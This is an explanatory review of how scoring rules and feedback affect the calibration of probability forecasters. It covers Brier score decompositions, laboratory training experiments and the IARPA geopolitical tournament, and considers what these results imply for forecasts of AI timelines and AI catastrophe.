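# Does feedback from scored probability forecasts improve calibration on AI timelines and risks?

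## Probability forecasts, scores and the feedback loop

A probability forecast gives the likelihood of an event as a number from 0 to 100%, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. People who make many such forecasts, and learn the outcome and their score each time, can compare their confidence with their record and adjust it. Researchers, investors and officials now estimate the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will match human abilities by a given year, or that it will cause a catastrophe. Part of the case for trusting these estimates rests on the record of scored forecasting in other fields. How far that record applies to AI depends on how the feedback works and how much of it AI forecasters receive.

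Suppose a forecasting site asks whether the gauge at the city airport will record at least 1 millimetre of rain on Saturday. The gauge, the threshold and the date are the question's criteria, without which people could disagree about whether a drizzle counted. A forecaster answers 90%. On Sunday the site's staff find that the gauge recorded no rain, so they resolve the question, or settle it by the written criteria, as "no". They compute a score from her forecast and the outcome, and show her the result, which is bad. She learns little from one dry Saturday, since things with a 10% chance do sometimes happen. After a season, though, she can look back at all the days to which she gave 90% and find that it rained on only 60% of them. The feedback loop closes if she changes her forecasts in response, for example by saying 70% on a morning when she would previously have said 90%.

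### Calibration and discrimination

At the end of the season she checked her calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% probability, about 70% of them happen. On the subjectivist view, which Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (2013) set out at the start of their review, *Calibration of probabilities*, a probability is a degree of belief, and the world contains no "correct" probability to compare it with. The check needs many forecasts because only a collection of forecasts has a frequency.

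A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still uninformative. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) borrows the example of a doctor who gives every newborn a 50% chance of being a boy. About half of all babies are boys, so the doctor is perfectly calibrated but lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Another doctor might say 100% for some babies and 0% for others and be wrong fairly often in both groups. If boys are much more common in the 100% group, her forecasts are still informative, although she is badly calibrated.

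*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) likewise points out that calibrated rain forecasts are easy to produce if they don't have to be informative. Zhu and Ebert note in their material on checking weather forecasts that a statistician can always correct miscalibration afterwards, for instance by reading each of the rain forecaster's 90%s as the 60% that her record supports, but that no such relabelling improves discrimination. The correction requires a record of past forecasts and their outcomes.

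### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

The most common score for yes/no questions comes from the United States Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that forecasters would study the scoring formula instead of the weather and report whatever scored best. His remedy, in the form now usual, is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

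Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The 90% forecast of rain for a Saturday that stayed dry scores 0.81; if it had rained, the forecast would have scored 0.01. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Brier added the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones. Ten actual rain forecasts in his paper scored 0.19 on that scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

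The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

Logarithmic score = ln(p) if the event happens, ln(1 − p) if it does not

The best possible logarithmic score is 0, and all others are negative. The logarithmic and Brier scores differ sharply for probabilities near 0% or 100%, which matters for anyone who forecasts unlikely disasters. Suppose one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.998. Their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9, and a person who had said 0% would get minus infinity.

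Both scores have the property that Brier was after. Take a forecaster who believes that an event has probability q and reports p. The Brier score she expects is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on what she reports, and (p − q)² is smallest, at zero, when p equals q, so her best report is her actual belief. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. Researchers in meteorology, economics and psychology built on the idea during the 1970s, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

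Some scores that look reasonable are not proper. Gneiting and Raftery give the example of the linear score, which equals the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.58 for saying 70% and 0.70 for saying 100%, so the linear score rewards exaggeration. A proper score removes that incentive, at least for a forecaster who cares only about the expected score, but it doesn't ensure that the forecaster's belief is a good one.

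### Taking a Brier score apart

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that a Brier score is the sum of three parts, for which Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + outcome variability

To compute them, sort the forecasts into groups by stated probability. In a group of n forecasts, let P be the stated probability and f the share of events that happened, and let F be the share that happened among all N forecasts. Then

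miscalibration = Σ (n/N)(f − P)²
discrimination = Σ (n/N)(f − F)²
outcome variability = F(1 − F)

Meteorologists call these terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. The name "reliability" can confuse newcomers because a large reliability term is bad. Outcome variability depends on the questions, and the forecaster can't control it.

Ten forecasts will do for an example.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Share that happened |
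|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 10% | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| All | 10 | 4 | 40% |

Miscalibration is ½(0.6 − 0.9)² + ½(0.2 − 0.1)² = 0.05. Discrimination is ½(0.6 − 0.4)² + ½(0.2 − 0.4)² = 0.04. Outcome variability is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The Brier score is therefore 0.05 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.25, and averaging the ten squared errors gives the same result.

Events in this forecaster's 90% group happened three times as often as events in her 10% group, so she can tell more likely events from less likely ones. Yet she scored 0.25, the same as if she had answered 50% to everything, because her exaggeration cancelled the benefit of her knowledge. Corrected forecasts of 60% and 20% would have scored 0.20. Siegert's derivation uses comparisons like these. Miscalibration is the issued score minus the score of the corrected forecasts (0.25 − 0.20), and discrimination is the score for always forecasting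 the overall frequency minus the score of the corrected forecasts (0.24 − 0.20).

Average scores are directly comparable only when they cover the same set of questions, as Gneiting and Raftery point out, because some sets are easier to predict than others. Ten forecasts are also far too few to judge a forecaster by. Even if 90% was the right probability for each of the five events in the top group, and the events were independent, three or fewer would happen about one time in twelve.

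### Three kinds of feedback

A forecaster can get several kinds of feedback after an event. Outcome feedback is whether the event happened. Performance feedback covers her calibration, her over- or underconfidence, and her scores across many forecasts. Environmental feedback is information about what predicts the event.

*Effects of feedback on probabilistic forecasts of stock prices* (Onkal and Muradoglu, 1995) illustrates the difference between outcome and performance feedback. Sixty-eight business students in Ankara forecast the weekly price changes of 34 companies on the Istanbul exchange, dividing their probability among six ranges from "increase more than 10%" to "decrease more than 10%". One group received only the closing prices, as outcome feedback. Another group also received an overall score, a calibration score and, for each range, the average probability they had stated beside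 the share of stocks that ended up there. A student in that second group could see if she had repeatedly overestimated the chance of large rises. Stone and Opel's example of environmental feedback is telling a doctor that a high fever goes with pneumonia, which teaches her about the disease but not about her own judgment.

Performance feedback comes in several forms. Benson and Önkal tested feedback on calibration separately from feedback on discrimination in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*. The form matters because a score alone is a poor guide to improvement. A forecaster who learns only that she scored 0.25 cannot tell whether she was too confident, as in the table above, or too cautious, answering 50% every time.

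Performance feedback requires a fair number of the forecaster's own questions to have resolved. A teacher can give environmental feedback before any of them resolve, but only if someone already knows from earlier cases what predicts the event.

### Over- and underconfidence

The most common form of miscalibration is overconfidence. To measure it on yes/no questions, researchers convert each forecast into an answer and a confidence level, so that a 10% chance of "yes" becomes "no" with 90% confidence. They then subtract the percentage of correct answers from the average confidence. In the ten forecasts above, average confidence was 90% and seven answers were right, so overconfidence was 20 percentage points. A negative result means underconfidence. This measure is coarser than calibration because overconfidence on some questions can cancel out underconfidence on others.

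The result also depends on how hard the questions are. Stone and Opel showed slides of artworks to students with no background in art history and asked which of two periods each work came from. Before any training, the students got about 57% of the hard slides right and were overconfident by about 18 points; on the easy slides they got about 74% right and were overconfident by about 4. Researchers call this the hard–easy effect, and on very easy questions people are often underconfident. A forecaster can therefore look better calibrated just because the questions got easier. Stone and Opel report that some psychologists consider part of the apparent overconfidence an artefact, because random error in judgment flattens the calibration curve even when people have no real tendency to exaggerate. Still, Bolger and Önkal-Atay report in *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions*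 that most studies of probability judgment have found overconfidence, and more of it on harder tasks.

For quantities and dates, forecasters often give a range instead of a single probability. A 90% interval is a range that the forecaster believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value, so over many questions nine in ten of her intervals should contain it. If only six in ten do, her intervals are too narrow and she is overconfident; if nearly all do, they are too wide and she is underconfident. Counting hits again tests only calibration. A forecast that a technology will arrive between next year and the year 3000 will rarely be wrong, but it is too wide to be useful, so Gneiting and Raftery propose a score for intervals that also takes account of their width.

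### Forecasts of AI timelines and AI risks

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a defined level of ability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, reviews timelines for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined mainly as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060. The 2023 survey's median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. On Metaculus, a website where users post probabilities and receive scores, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, under criteria less demanding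 than many definitions of AGI.

A forecast of AI risk is usually a single probability that AI causes some defined catastrophe by a given date. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise on threats to humanity, domain experts debated such forecasts with superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Sarma and colleagues report that the two groups still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured discussion.

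People want calibrated forecasts because they have to act on them. An official deciding whether a precaution is worth its cost multiplies the loss from a possible disaster by the disaster's probability. If events that forecasters put at 10% happen one time in ten, the official can use the figure as it stands. If they happen one time in a hundred, or four times in ten, the result will be wrong even if the rest of the calculation is right. Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers to treat predictions of specific years as tentative. They consider these predictions a weak signal, partly because such predictions have no track record.

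The first steps of the feedback loop exist for AI. Forecasters state plenty of probabilities, and sites such as Metaculus write criteria for their questions, though the criteria define a narrower target than most people mean by AGI. AGI would be a one-time event and it has not happened, so nobody has a resolved forecast of its arrival to score. Smaller questions do resolve, such as whether a model will pass a given mark on a test by a given year, and these can provide scores and feedback. For the large questions, *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) is discouraging. It shows that people who get no outcome feedback should expect to be well calibrated on a set of similar events only if they regard those events as independent. Many questions about AI are plainly not independent, since one unexpectedly fast year would change the answers to dozens of them at once.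 Which steps of the loop exist for forecasts of AI timelines and risks, and can practice on questions that have all the steps make up for the missing ones?

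## What each kind of feedback changes in experiments

Psychologists can collect probability judgments, score them and give feedback in one afternoon if they use quiz questions instead of future events. A participant says which of two cities has more people and how likely she is to be right, and the experimenter already knows the answer. Two hundred such answers make a usable calibration record, which someone forecasting elections or inventions might need years to build up. Feedback is therefore most likely to improve calibration in these experiments. They also show what people learn from feedback, and so which of those lessons could apply to questions about AI.

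### Most of the gain comes at once

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 general-knowledge questions, each with two possible answers. After every session, as Stone and Opel describe it, participants received a personal calibration graph, their Brier score and their overconfidence, and discussed them with the experimenters for five to ten minutes. They were never told which of their answers were right, so they could learn from the feedback how often they were right when they said 90%, but not facts about the questions' topics, such as cities or history.

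Calibration improved considerably after the first round of feedback, but little over the other ten sessions. A second experiment with only three sessions had the same result. About a third of the participants had used probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before training. Discrimination did not improve, which is unsurprising, since a calibration graph contains no information about which city is larger.

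One explanation for the speed comes from Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), who suggest that a person first has a feeling of confidence and then translates it into a number. People are right more often when they state higher probabilities, so the feeling carries some information, and miscalibration may come mainly from the translation. Someone who says 98% when she feels nearly certain, but is right only 80% of the time, could correct that after one look at her graph. The correction should then work on any task that gives her the same feeling, but Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found only modest carry-over to several related tasks and none to two others.

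Benson and Önkal also found a sudden improvement, though it came later. Their participants made 55 forecasts of football games in each of four sessions and received feedback before each of the last three. Some learned only the outcomes. Others received feedback on calibration, on discrimination (how well they told winners from losers), or on a "covariance" breakdown of the Brier score, which includes the gap between a person's average forecast for events that happened and for events that did not. Calibration feedback improved calibration and reduced the tendency to give events too high a probability. All of the improvement came between the second and third sessions, after people had made 110 forecasts and seen two reports. The discrimination and covariance reports helped little more than the outcomes alone, and discrimination is hard to improve without learning something about football.

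The reports did change how people used numbers. Participants who received any form of performance feedback moved from two-digit probabilities, such as 0.75, to one-digit ones, such as 0.8. Those who received calibration or discrimination feedback also used fewer different values. Part of what people learn from a report may therefore be a simpler way of using the probability scale.

### Learning from outcomes alone

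Outcome feedback had very little effect on Benson and Önkal's forecasters. In Onkal and Muradoglu's stock-price experiment, only the group with performance feedback improved its average score. Kadane and Lichtenstein show that a forecaster who knows how all earlier events turned out always expects to be calibrated, so in theory outcomes should be enough for calibration, but she has to tally the results herself.

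Outcome feedback had larger effects in other experiments, and not always in the same direction. In 1987, Arkes and colleagues gave people five practice questions that looked easy but were hard, and told half the participants the answers. On 30 further questions, the uninformed half was overconfident, while the informed half leaned slightly towards underconfidence. In 1997, Stankov and Crawford gave people the outcomes on a vocabulary test, and overconfidence rose. Comparing the two studies, Stone and Opel propose that outcome feedback helps to the extent that it gives people an accurate idea of how well they are doing. The informed participants in the 1987 study were shocked by their results, while those in the 1997 study presumably found that they were doing better than they had thought. This explanation fits a third experiment, by Petrusic and Baranski, in which outcome feedback improved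 calibration on a difficult task but not on an easy one.

Not every study favours performance feedback. In a 2012 experiment by Du and colleagues, it added nothing to outcome feedback, according to the literature review in Kelly and Mandel's *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*. Still, the five trick questions are a warning for any field in which few questions resolve, because a handful of surprises can change people's confidence a good deal and may leave it too high or too low.

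### Coaching compared with lectures

Stone and Opel used art slides to compare performance feedback with environmental feedback. Their 84 students heard a short explanation of calibration, then saw 100 slides, half hard and half easy, and gave the probability that each work came from the later of two periods. The students then had 45 minutes of training and saw 100 new slides.

During the training period, 29 students each received a calibration graph and two to five minutes of coaching that emphasized avoiding unwarranted extreme probabilities. Another 30 heard a half-hour lecture on the typical features of four art periods and practised on 20 slides. The remaining 25, the control group, did an unrelated task. The table gives the averages before and after.

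| Measure | Coaching | Lecture | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence, hard slides | 0.188 → 0.106 | 0.176 → 0.184 | 0.188 → 0.168 |
| Overconfidence, easy slides | 0.042 → −0.022 | 0.041 → 0.112 | 0.049 → 0.023 |
| Miscalibration, hard slides | 0.095 → 0.067 | 0.094 → 0.090 | 0.094 → 0.093 |
| Discrimination, hard slides | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
| Correct answers, hard slides | 56% → 58% | 57% → 71% | 58% → 60% |
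| Brier score, hard slides | 0.293 → 0.259 | 0.287 → 0.233 | 0.286 → 0.273 |

Coaching reduced overconfidence on the hard slides by 8 percentage points, compared with 2 in the control group, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05). The miscalibration term of the Brier score also fell, but not significantly more than it did without training (p = 0.07). The evidence that coaching improved calibration therefore rests on overconfidence, the coarser of the two measures. On the easy slides, the coached students went from overconfident to slightly underconfident, but this change did not differ significantly from the control group's (p = 0.21). Their discrimination stayed about the same throughout.

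The lecture had nearly the opposite effect. Students who heard it got 14 percentage points more of the hard slides right, and their discrimination rose by about 70%. But on the easy slides their overconfidence almost tripled. They knew they had learned something but couldn't tell how much, so they assumed it was a lot, which Stone and Opel consider a reasonable mistake. On the hard slides, the new knowledge improved their Brier score more than the excess confidence worsened it. The lecture group finished with the best score, and only its improvement was significantly larger than the control group's.

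Extra information can also raise confidence without adding knowledge. In a 1965 study by Oskamp, cited by Stone and Opel, psychologists answered questions about a patient as they read more about his life. Their confidence kept rising, but their accuracy hardly changed. A person who reads widely about AI but never sees her own calibration record could resemble either Stone and Opel's lecture group or Oskamp's psychologists, and she would find it hard to tell which.

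### The hard–easy effect

The hard–easy effect arises because people's confidence changes too little when the difficulty changes. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) measured this shortfall in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* They gave 500 questions to 12 untrained people, 15 people who had completed their earlier training experiments, and eight experts, meaning researchers who had studied overconfidence in others, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff themselves.

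Earlier researchers had often defined a hard question as one that many participants got wrong, which by itself exaggerates the effect. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff fixed the difficulty beforehand. Most questions asked which of two places had more people, and the rest compared two distances or two dates. A question counted as easy if one of the two numbers was much larger than the other. Participants got 81% of the easy questions right and 58% of the hard ones. The measure of interest was

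sensitivity = (C_easy − C_hard) / (P_easy − P_hard)

where C is a person's average confidence and P her percentage of correct answers. A value of 1 means that confidence rises as fast as accuracy, and 0 means that she is equally confident whatever the difficulty. The experts averaged 0.60, the untrained group 0.37 and the trained group 0.30. The gap between the trained and untrained groups was not statistically significant.

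With a sensitivity of 0.30, a person whose accuracy rises by 23 points from hard to easy questions raises her confidence by only 7, so she can't be well calibrated on both sets. If she lowers all her probabilities to fit the hard questions, she will be badly underconfident on the easy ones. At some difficulty in between, her confidence matches her accuracy. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated that this would happen at about 78% correct answers for the untrained group, 63% for the trained group and 58% for the experts.

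These estimates cast doubt on the apparent success of training. On the 500 questions together, the trained group was clearly the best calibrated, with a miscalibration term of 0.0055, against 0.0118 for the untrained group and 0.0100 for the experts. The training had taken place three months to a year earlier, so some effect had lasted. But the trained people got about 67% of the answers right, the same share as in the last round of their training. They may have learned a level of confidence that suited questions of that difficulty and then, as Lichtenstein and Fischhoff concede, been lucky enough to get similarly difficult questions again. The difference in claims of certainty is harder to attribute to luck. Untrained people claimed to be certain in 22% of their answers and were right in 85% of those, while trained people claimed certainty in under 10% and were right in 96%.

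Teaching people the subject can produce an apparent gain in the same way. In a 1977 experiment described by Stone and Opel, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff taught people to tell European from American handwriting. The trained participants got 71% right, compared with 51% for the others, and had better calibration scores. Someone who gets 51% right on a scale that starts at 50% can hardly avoid overconfidence, so calibration would have looked better even if nobody had become better at judging their own knowledge. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff attributed the improvement to the hard–easy effect. To rule out such false gains, experimenters have to test people on questions of varying difficulty, as Stone and Opel did.

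Deliberately correcting for difficulty is awkward because a person would have to notice that she feels sure, separately notice that people tend to get that kind of question wrong, and then lower her probability. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff doubt that people experience difficulty as anything apart from their own uncertainty. Both had above-average sensitivity even among the experts, and neither could explain how they did it.

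The effect limits what a good record on practice questions can show about AI forecasts. A forecaster may be well calibrated on whether particular models will reach particular test scores within a year because her level of confidence suits questions of that difficulty. If the date of AGI is much harder to foresee, the same habits will make her overconfident about it, and she will have no percentage of correct answers on such questions to check her confidence against.

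### Better self-monitoring or just less confidence?

People who become better calibrated after training may have learned to monitor themselves, giving high probabilities when they have good grounds and low ones when they don't. Or they may simply have learned to be less sure of everything. Either lesson reduces miscalibration in people who start out overconfident, as most participants do. In people who start out underconfident, self-monitoring should still help, but being less sure of everything would make calibration worse.

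Kelly and Mandel found such a case by accident when they tested a commercial online course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The course takes three to four hours, includes several calibration tests with feedback, and teaches two techniques. In the first, a trainee who is 80% sure of an answer imagines choosing between a bet that pays $1,000 if she is right and a wheel that gives her an 80% chance of $1,000. If she prefers the wheel, she should lower her probability, and if she prefers to bet on her answer, she should raise it. In the second, she assumes that her answer is wrong, thinks of reasons why, and adjusts.

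The analysts took one test about a week before the course and another after it, usually within a few days. Each test had 20 yes/no questions and asked for 20 intervals, all on the populations of large cities. The analysts were overconfident on the intervals, as only about 56% of their 90% intervals contained the true figure, averaged over the two tests. They were underconfident on the yes/no questions, by 12 percentage points on average. After the course, their intervals improved by roughly one standard deviation, a large effect, but they became significantly more underconfident on the yes/no questions. Their accuracy on those questions fell from 80% to 76%, so their confidence must have fallen by more than four points.

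Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course lowered confidence without improving self-monitoring. The course's content makes this plausible, because trainees hear repeatedly that most people are overconfident, practise finding reasons why they are wrong, and learn to start from extremely wide intervals. The course would have looked excellent if Kelly and Mandel had tested only intervals, and harmful if they had tested only yes/no questions.

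The study had no control group, so practice or differences between the two question sets could explain part of the changes, although Kelly and Mandel matched the sets using data from an earlier experiment. The interval result also cannot settle the dispute by itself, because the probability was fixed at 90% and anyone whose intervals are too narrow has to widen them, whether from insight or general caution.

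Kelly and Mandel add that better self-monitoring should have helped the same analysts on both tasks, but those who improved most on one were not those who improved most on the other (the correlation was −0.06). This argument is weaker because a general loss of confidence should also have affected the same people on both tasks, yet the changes in over- and underconfidence were also uncorrelated (−0.10). With only 20 questions per test, luck alone moves a person's percentage of correct answers by about nine points either way, which could hide a real connection.

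Two older results support the view that people mostly learn caution. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's study, the eight experts had no training but knew that people are usually overconfident, and all of them were underconfident. Some years earlier, similar staff at an Oregon research institute who knew nothing about calibration had been severely overconfident. The experts had apparently overcorrected. But they were also the most sensitive to difficulty, so their caution does not rule out some skill.

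The other result is in Stone and Opel's data. After coaching, students rarely answered 0% or 100%, and most of their probabilities lay between 30% and 70%. Their average confidence (accuracy plus overconfidence) was about 69% on the hard slides, where they got 58% right, and 72% on the easy ones, where they got 75% right. Coaching had lowered their confidence on both kinds of slide, but the gap between the two confidence levels was almost as small as before.

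The best evidence on the other side comes from Bolger and Önkal-Atay, who asked people to give ranges for the next values of time series that differed in trend, scale and noise (random variation). The ranges were too narrow at first and improved significantly after feedback. Participants seem to have learned to judge how noisy each series was, since for the most part they did not simply make every range enormous. The noise was visible in the past values, so they could use it to decide how wide each range should be. A question about the population of Helsinki offers no comparable sign of how wrong an answer is likely to be.

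Experiments with a visual task suggest that feedback can do more than lower everyone's confidence. *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* (Haddara and Rahnev, 2022) reports two of them. In the first, 443 people were randomly assigned to receive feedback or none. They saw a grid of Xs and Os for half a second, judged which letter was more common, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The feedback group then saw the word "correct" or "wrong". In the second experiment, 75 people did this 500 times a day for seven days. Feedback did not make people better at the task, and even after a week it had not made them better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. It did improve calibration in one sense, because the people who were better at the task became more likely to be the more confident ones.

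That pattern would not have changed if feedback had lowered everybody's confidence equally, so people must have adjusted by different amounts, depending on how good they were. But they rated their confidence from 1 to 4 instead of giving probabilities, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone's confidence was at the right level.

The studies suggest an answer between the two positions. People learn from feedback roughly how confident to be on average in a given task, though they sometimes overcorrect. They seldom learn which of their answers deserve more confidence, unless the questions contain visible signs of difficulty, as the noisy series did. This is a modest benefit for AI forecasts, because the right average confidence has to be learned from questions that have already resolved.

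### Feedback without a coach

In the experiments by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff and by Stone and Opel, someone explained the graph to each participant in person. Forecasting sites cannot do that for thousands of users, so it matters whether automatic feedback also works. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, argues that a score meant for training needs other qualities besides being proper. Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, tested one such score, a logarithmic score modified to be easier to understand.

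Participants in two experiments (610 and 871 people) chose which of two cities was larger and stated their confidence. One group received no feedback. People in a second group learned after each question whether they were right and, after each block, their percentage of correct answers. People in a third group also received their score on each question and, after each block, their overall over- or underconfidence. Neither form of feedback improved calibration. People with a more open-minded style of thinking were better calibrated overall, but they did not improve more than others.

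These samples are much larger than those behind the favourable results. Stone and Opel coached 29 students, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff trained 24 people across their two experiments. The treatments differed, so the null result doesn't refute the favourable ones. Martin and Mandel note that successful training has usually involved intensive sessions with experienced facilitators. Stone and Opel's students were also told directly to avoid extreme probabilities, and some apparent learning from feedback may be compliance with such advice.

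## Whether training carries over to real forecasts

Most of the experiments so far used questions whose answers somebody already knew. A person who forecasts a ceasefire has to wait months for the answer, and in the meantime she can read the news and revise her probability. Training that works on quiz questions may therefore not work for real forecasts.

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) found that military and civilian officials were similarly overconfident about current facts and future events. The 1,894 officials, from more than forty NATO allies and partners, made 63,130 judgments. Most questions concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others concerned the future, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. Statements the officials gave a 90% chance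 were true less than 60% of the time, and 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain in every judgment.

Two minutes of training significantly reduced national security officials' overconfidence. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) describes the training as a brief look at data on how overconfident people tend to be. A warning can therefore make people more cautious without any feedback on their own judgments. But a quick survey can't show whether the caution lasts, or whether people stay cautious after weeks of thinking about one question.

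### An hour of training, then months of forecasts

The best evidence on real forecasts comes from a tournament sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the United States intelligence agencies. Five university groups recruited volunteers to forecast events such as a Russian missile test or a no-fly zone over Syria. After two years one group, the Good Judgment Project, was so far ahead that IARPA stopped funding the other four.

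The project's researchers also ran an experiment in which they randomly assigned their volunteers to receive training or none, and to work alone or in an online team. The training took less than an hour, and forecasters completed it before making any forecasts. It taught them to average several estimates, use statistical models where they could, and watch for both overconfidence and excessive caution. It also included a short quiz on which they stated their confidence and then learned how accurate they had been.

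The training emphasized comparison classes, which are sets of similar past cases that show how often an event happens. In September 2011 the project asked whether a deadly clash involving government forces would occur in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that the best forecasters began at about 20%, roughly the rate for past four-month periods, and lowered their forecasts as weeks passed without a clash. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams did worse on this question than untrained people working alone. A sound method can do worse than a poor one on any single question, so comparing methods requires many questions.

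*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared the groups over all four years, with 100 to 150 questions per year. The project used Brier's original scale from 0 to 2, on which a constant 50% forecast scores 0.50 on a yes/no question.

| Tournament year | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2012–13 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
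| 2013–14 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The difference was statistically significant every year. In the first year, some volunteers instead took a course on imagining best and worst cases and questioning assumptions, and they improved by 11%. These gains are modest for an individual forecast, but the training took less than an hour and its effect lasted for a tournament season of about nine months.

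Training improved discrimination as well as calibration. Mellers and colleagues analysed the first two years and found stronger evidence for the improvement in discrimination (p < 0.001 in both years) than for the improvement in calibration (p-values just under 0.05). In Stone and Opel's experiment, neither the coaching nor the lecture had improved both. The project's course may have helped with both because it combined a warning about overconfidence with advice on how to find informative evidence.

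Chang and colleagues also looked at which parts of the course were useful. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which of its principles they had used in explaining a forecast. Forecasts explained with comparison classes were more accurate than others. The political lessons added in the third year, about topics such as powerful individuals and the customs of institutions, showed no such benefit. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to use particular principles, and comparison classes may simply be easier to find for easier questions.

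### Separating training, teams, selection and practice

Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, examined 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions from the competition's first three years. For each forecast, they treated the probability given to the most likely outcome as the person's confidence. Average confidence was 65.4% and people were right 63.3% of the time, so they were overconfident by about 2 percentage points (the paper's summary gives 3). Laboratory studies had found average overconfidence of about 9 points, according to a review the paper cites.

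Much of the remaining error came from claims of certainty. Nearly 8% of forecasts gave an outcome a 100% probability, but only 84% of these came true, compared with 90% of forecasts made with 95% confidence. Claims of certainty made in the first fifth of the time a question was open did worst and, according to Mellers and colleagues, were right only about 70% of the time.

The next table shows Brier scores from the second year at three points while questions were open, and overconfidence over the three years. Moore and colleagues left superforecasters out of their analysis.

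| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 2.0 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.7 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 | – |

Training more than halved overconfidence among people working alone. Their confidence fell by 1.4 points and their accuracy rose by 0.8, so most of the improvement came from greater caution, as in several of the laboratory studies. By contrast, untrained team members were slightly more confident than untrained people working alone, but were right 2.2 points more often. Team members could share news articles and criticise each other's reasoning, and those who commented more tended to be more accurate.

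The superforecasters show the largest differences in the table. After the first year, the project placed its 60 best performers, about 2% of its forecasters, in five elite teams. Their scores did not fall back towards the average in the second year, as would be expected if their success had been luck. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (2015) reports the same result two years in a row. Superforecasters were better calibrated than trained members of ordinary teams, but much of their advantage was in discrimination.

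Selection explains at least part of this. Tetlock and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, followed 743 participants for two years and found that forecasting skill was surprisingly consistent, with cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness among its predictors. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, likewise treat skill as a stable trait and found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy. But when the project selected its best performers, it also gave them skilled teammates and a flattering title. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. Without a comparison group of equally good forecasters who stayed in ordinary teams, we can't tell how much of their success came from ability and how much from their new circumstances. Either way, a superforecaster's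 record is mainly a reason to trust that person, and only weak evidence that feedback from scores would make someone else as good.

Chang and colleagues found no significant benefit from a previous year in the tournament by itself. In the second year, untrained forecasters who had competed in the first year scored 0.39, the same as untrained newcomers. In the third year, the veterans scored 0.36 and the newcomers 0.33. The comparison is slightly biased against the veterans, because the project had promoted the best of them to the elite teams.

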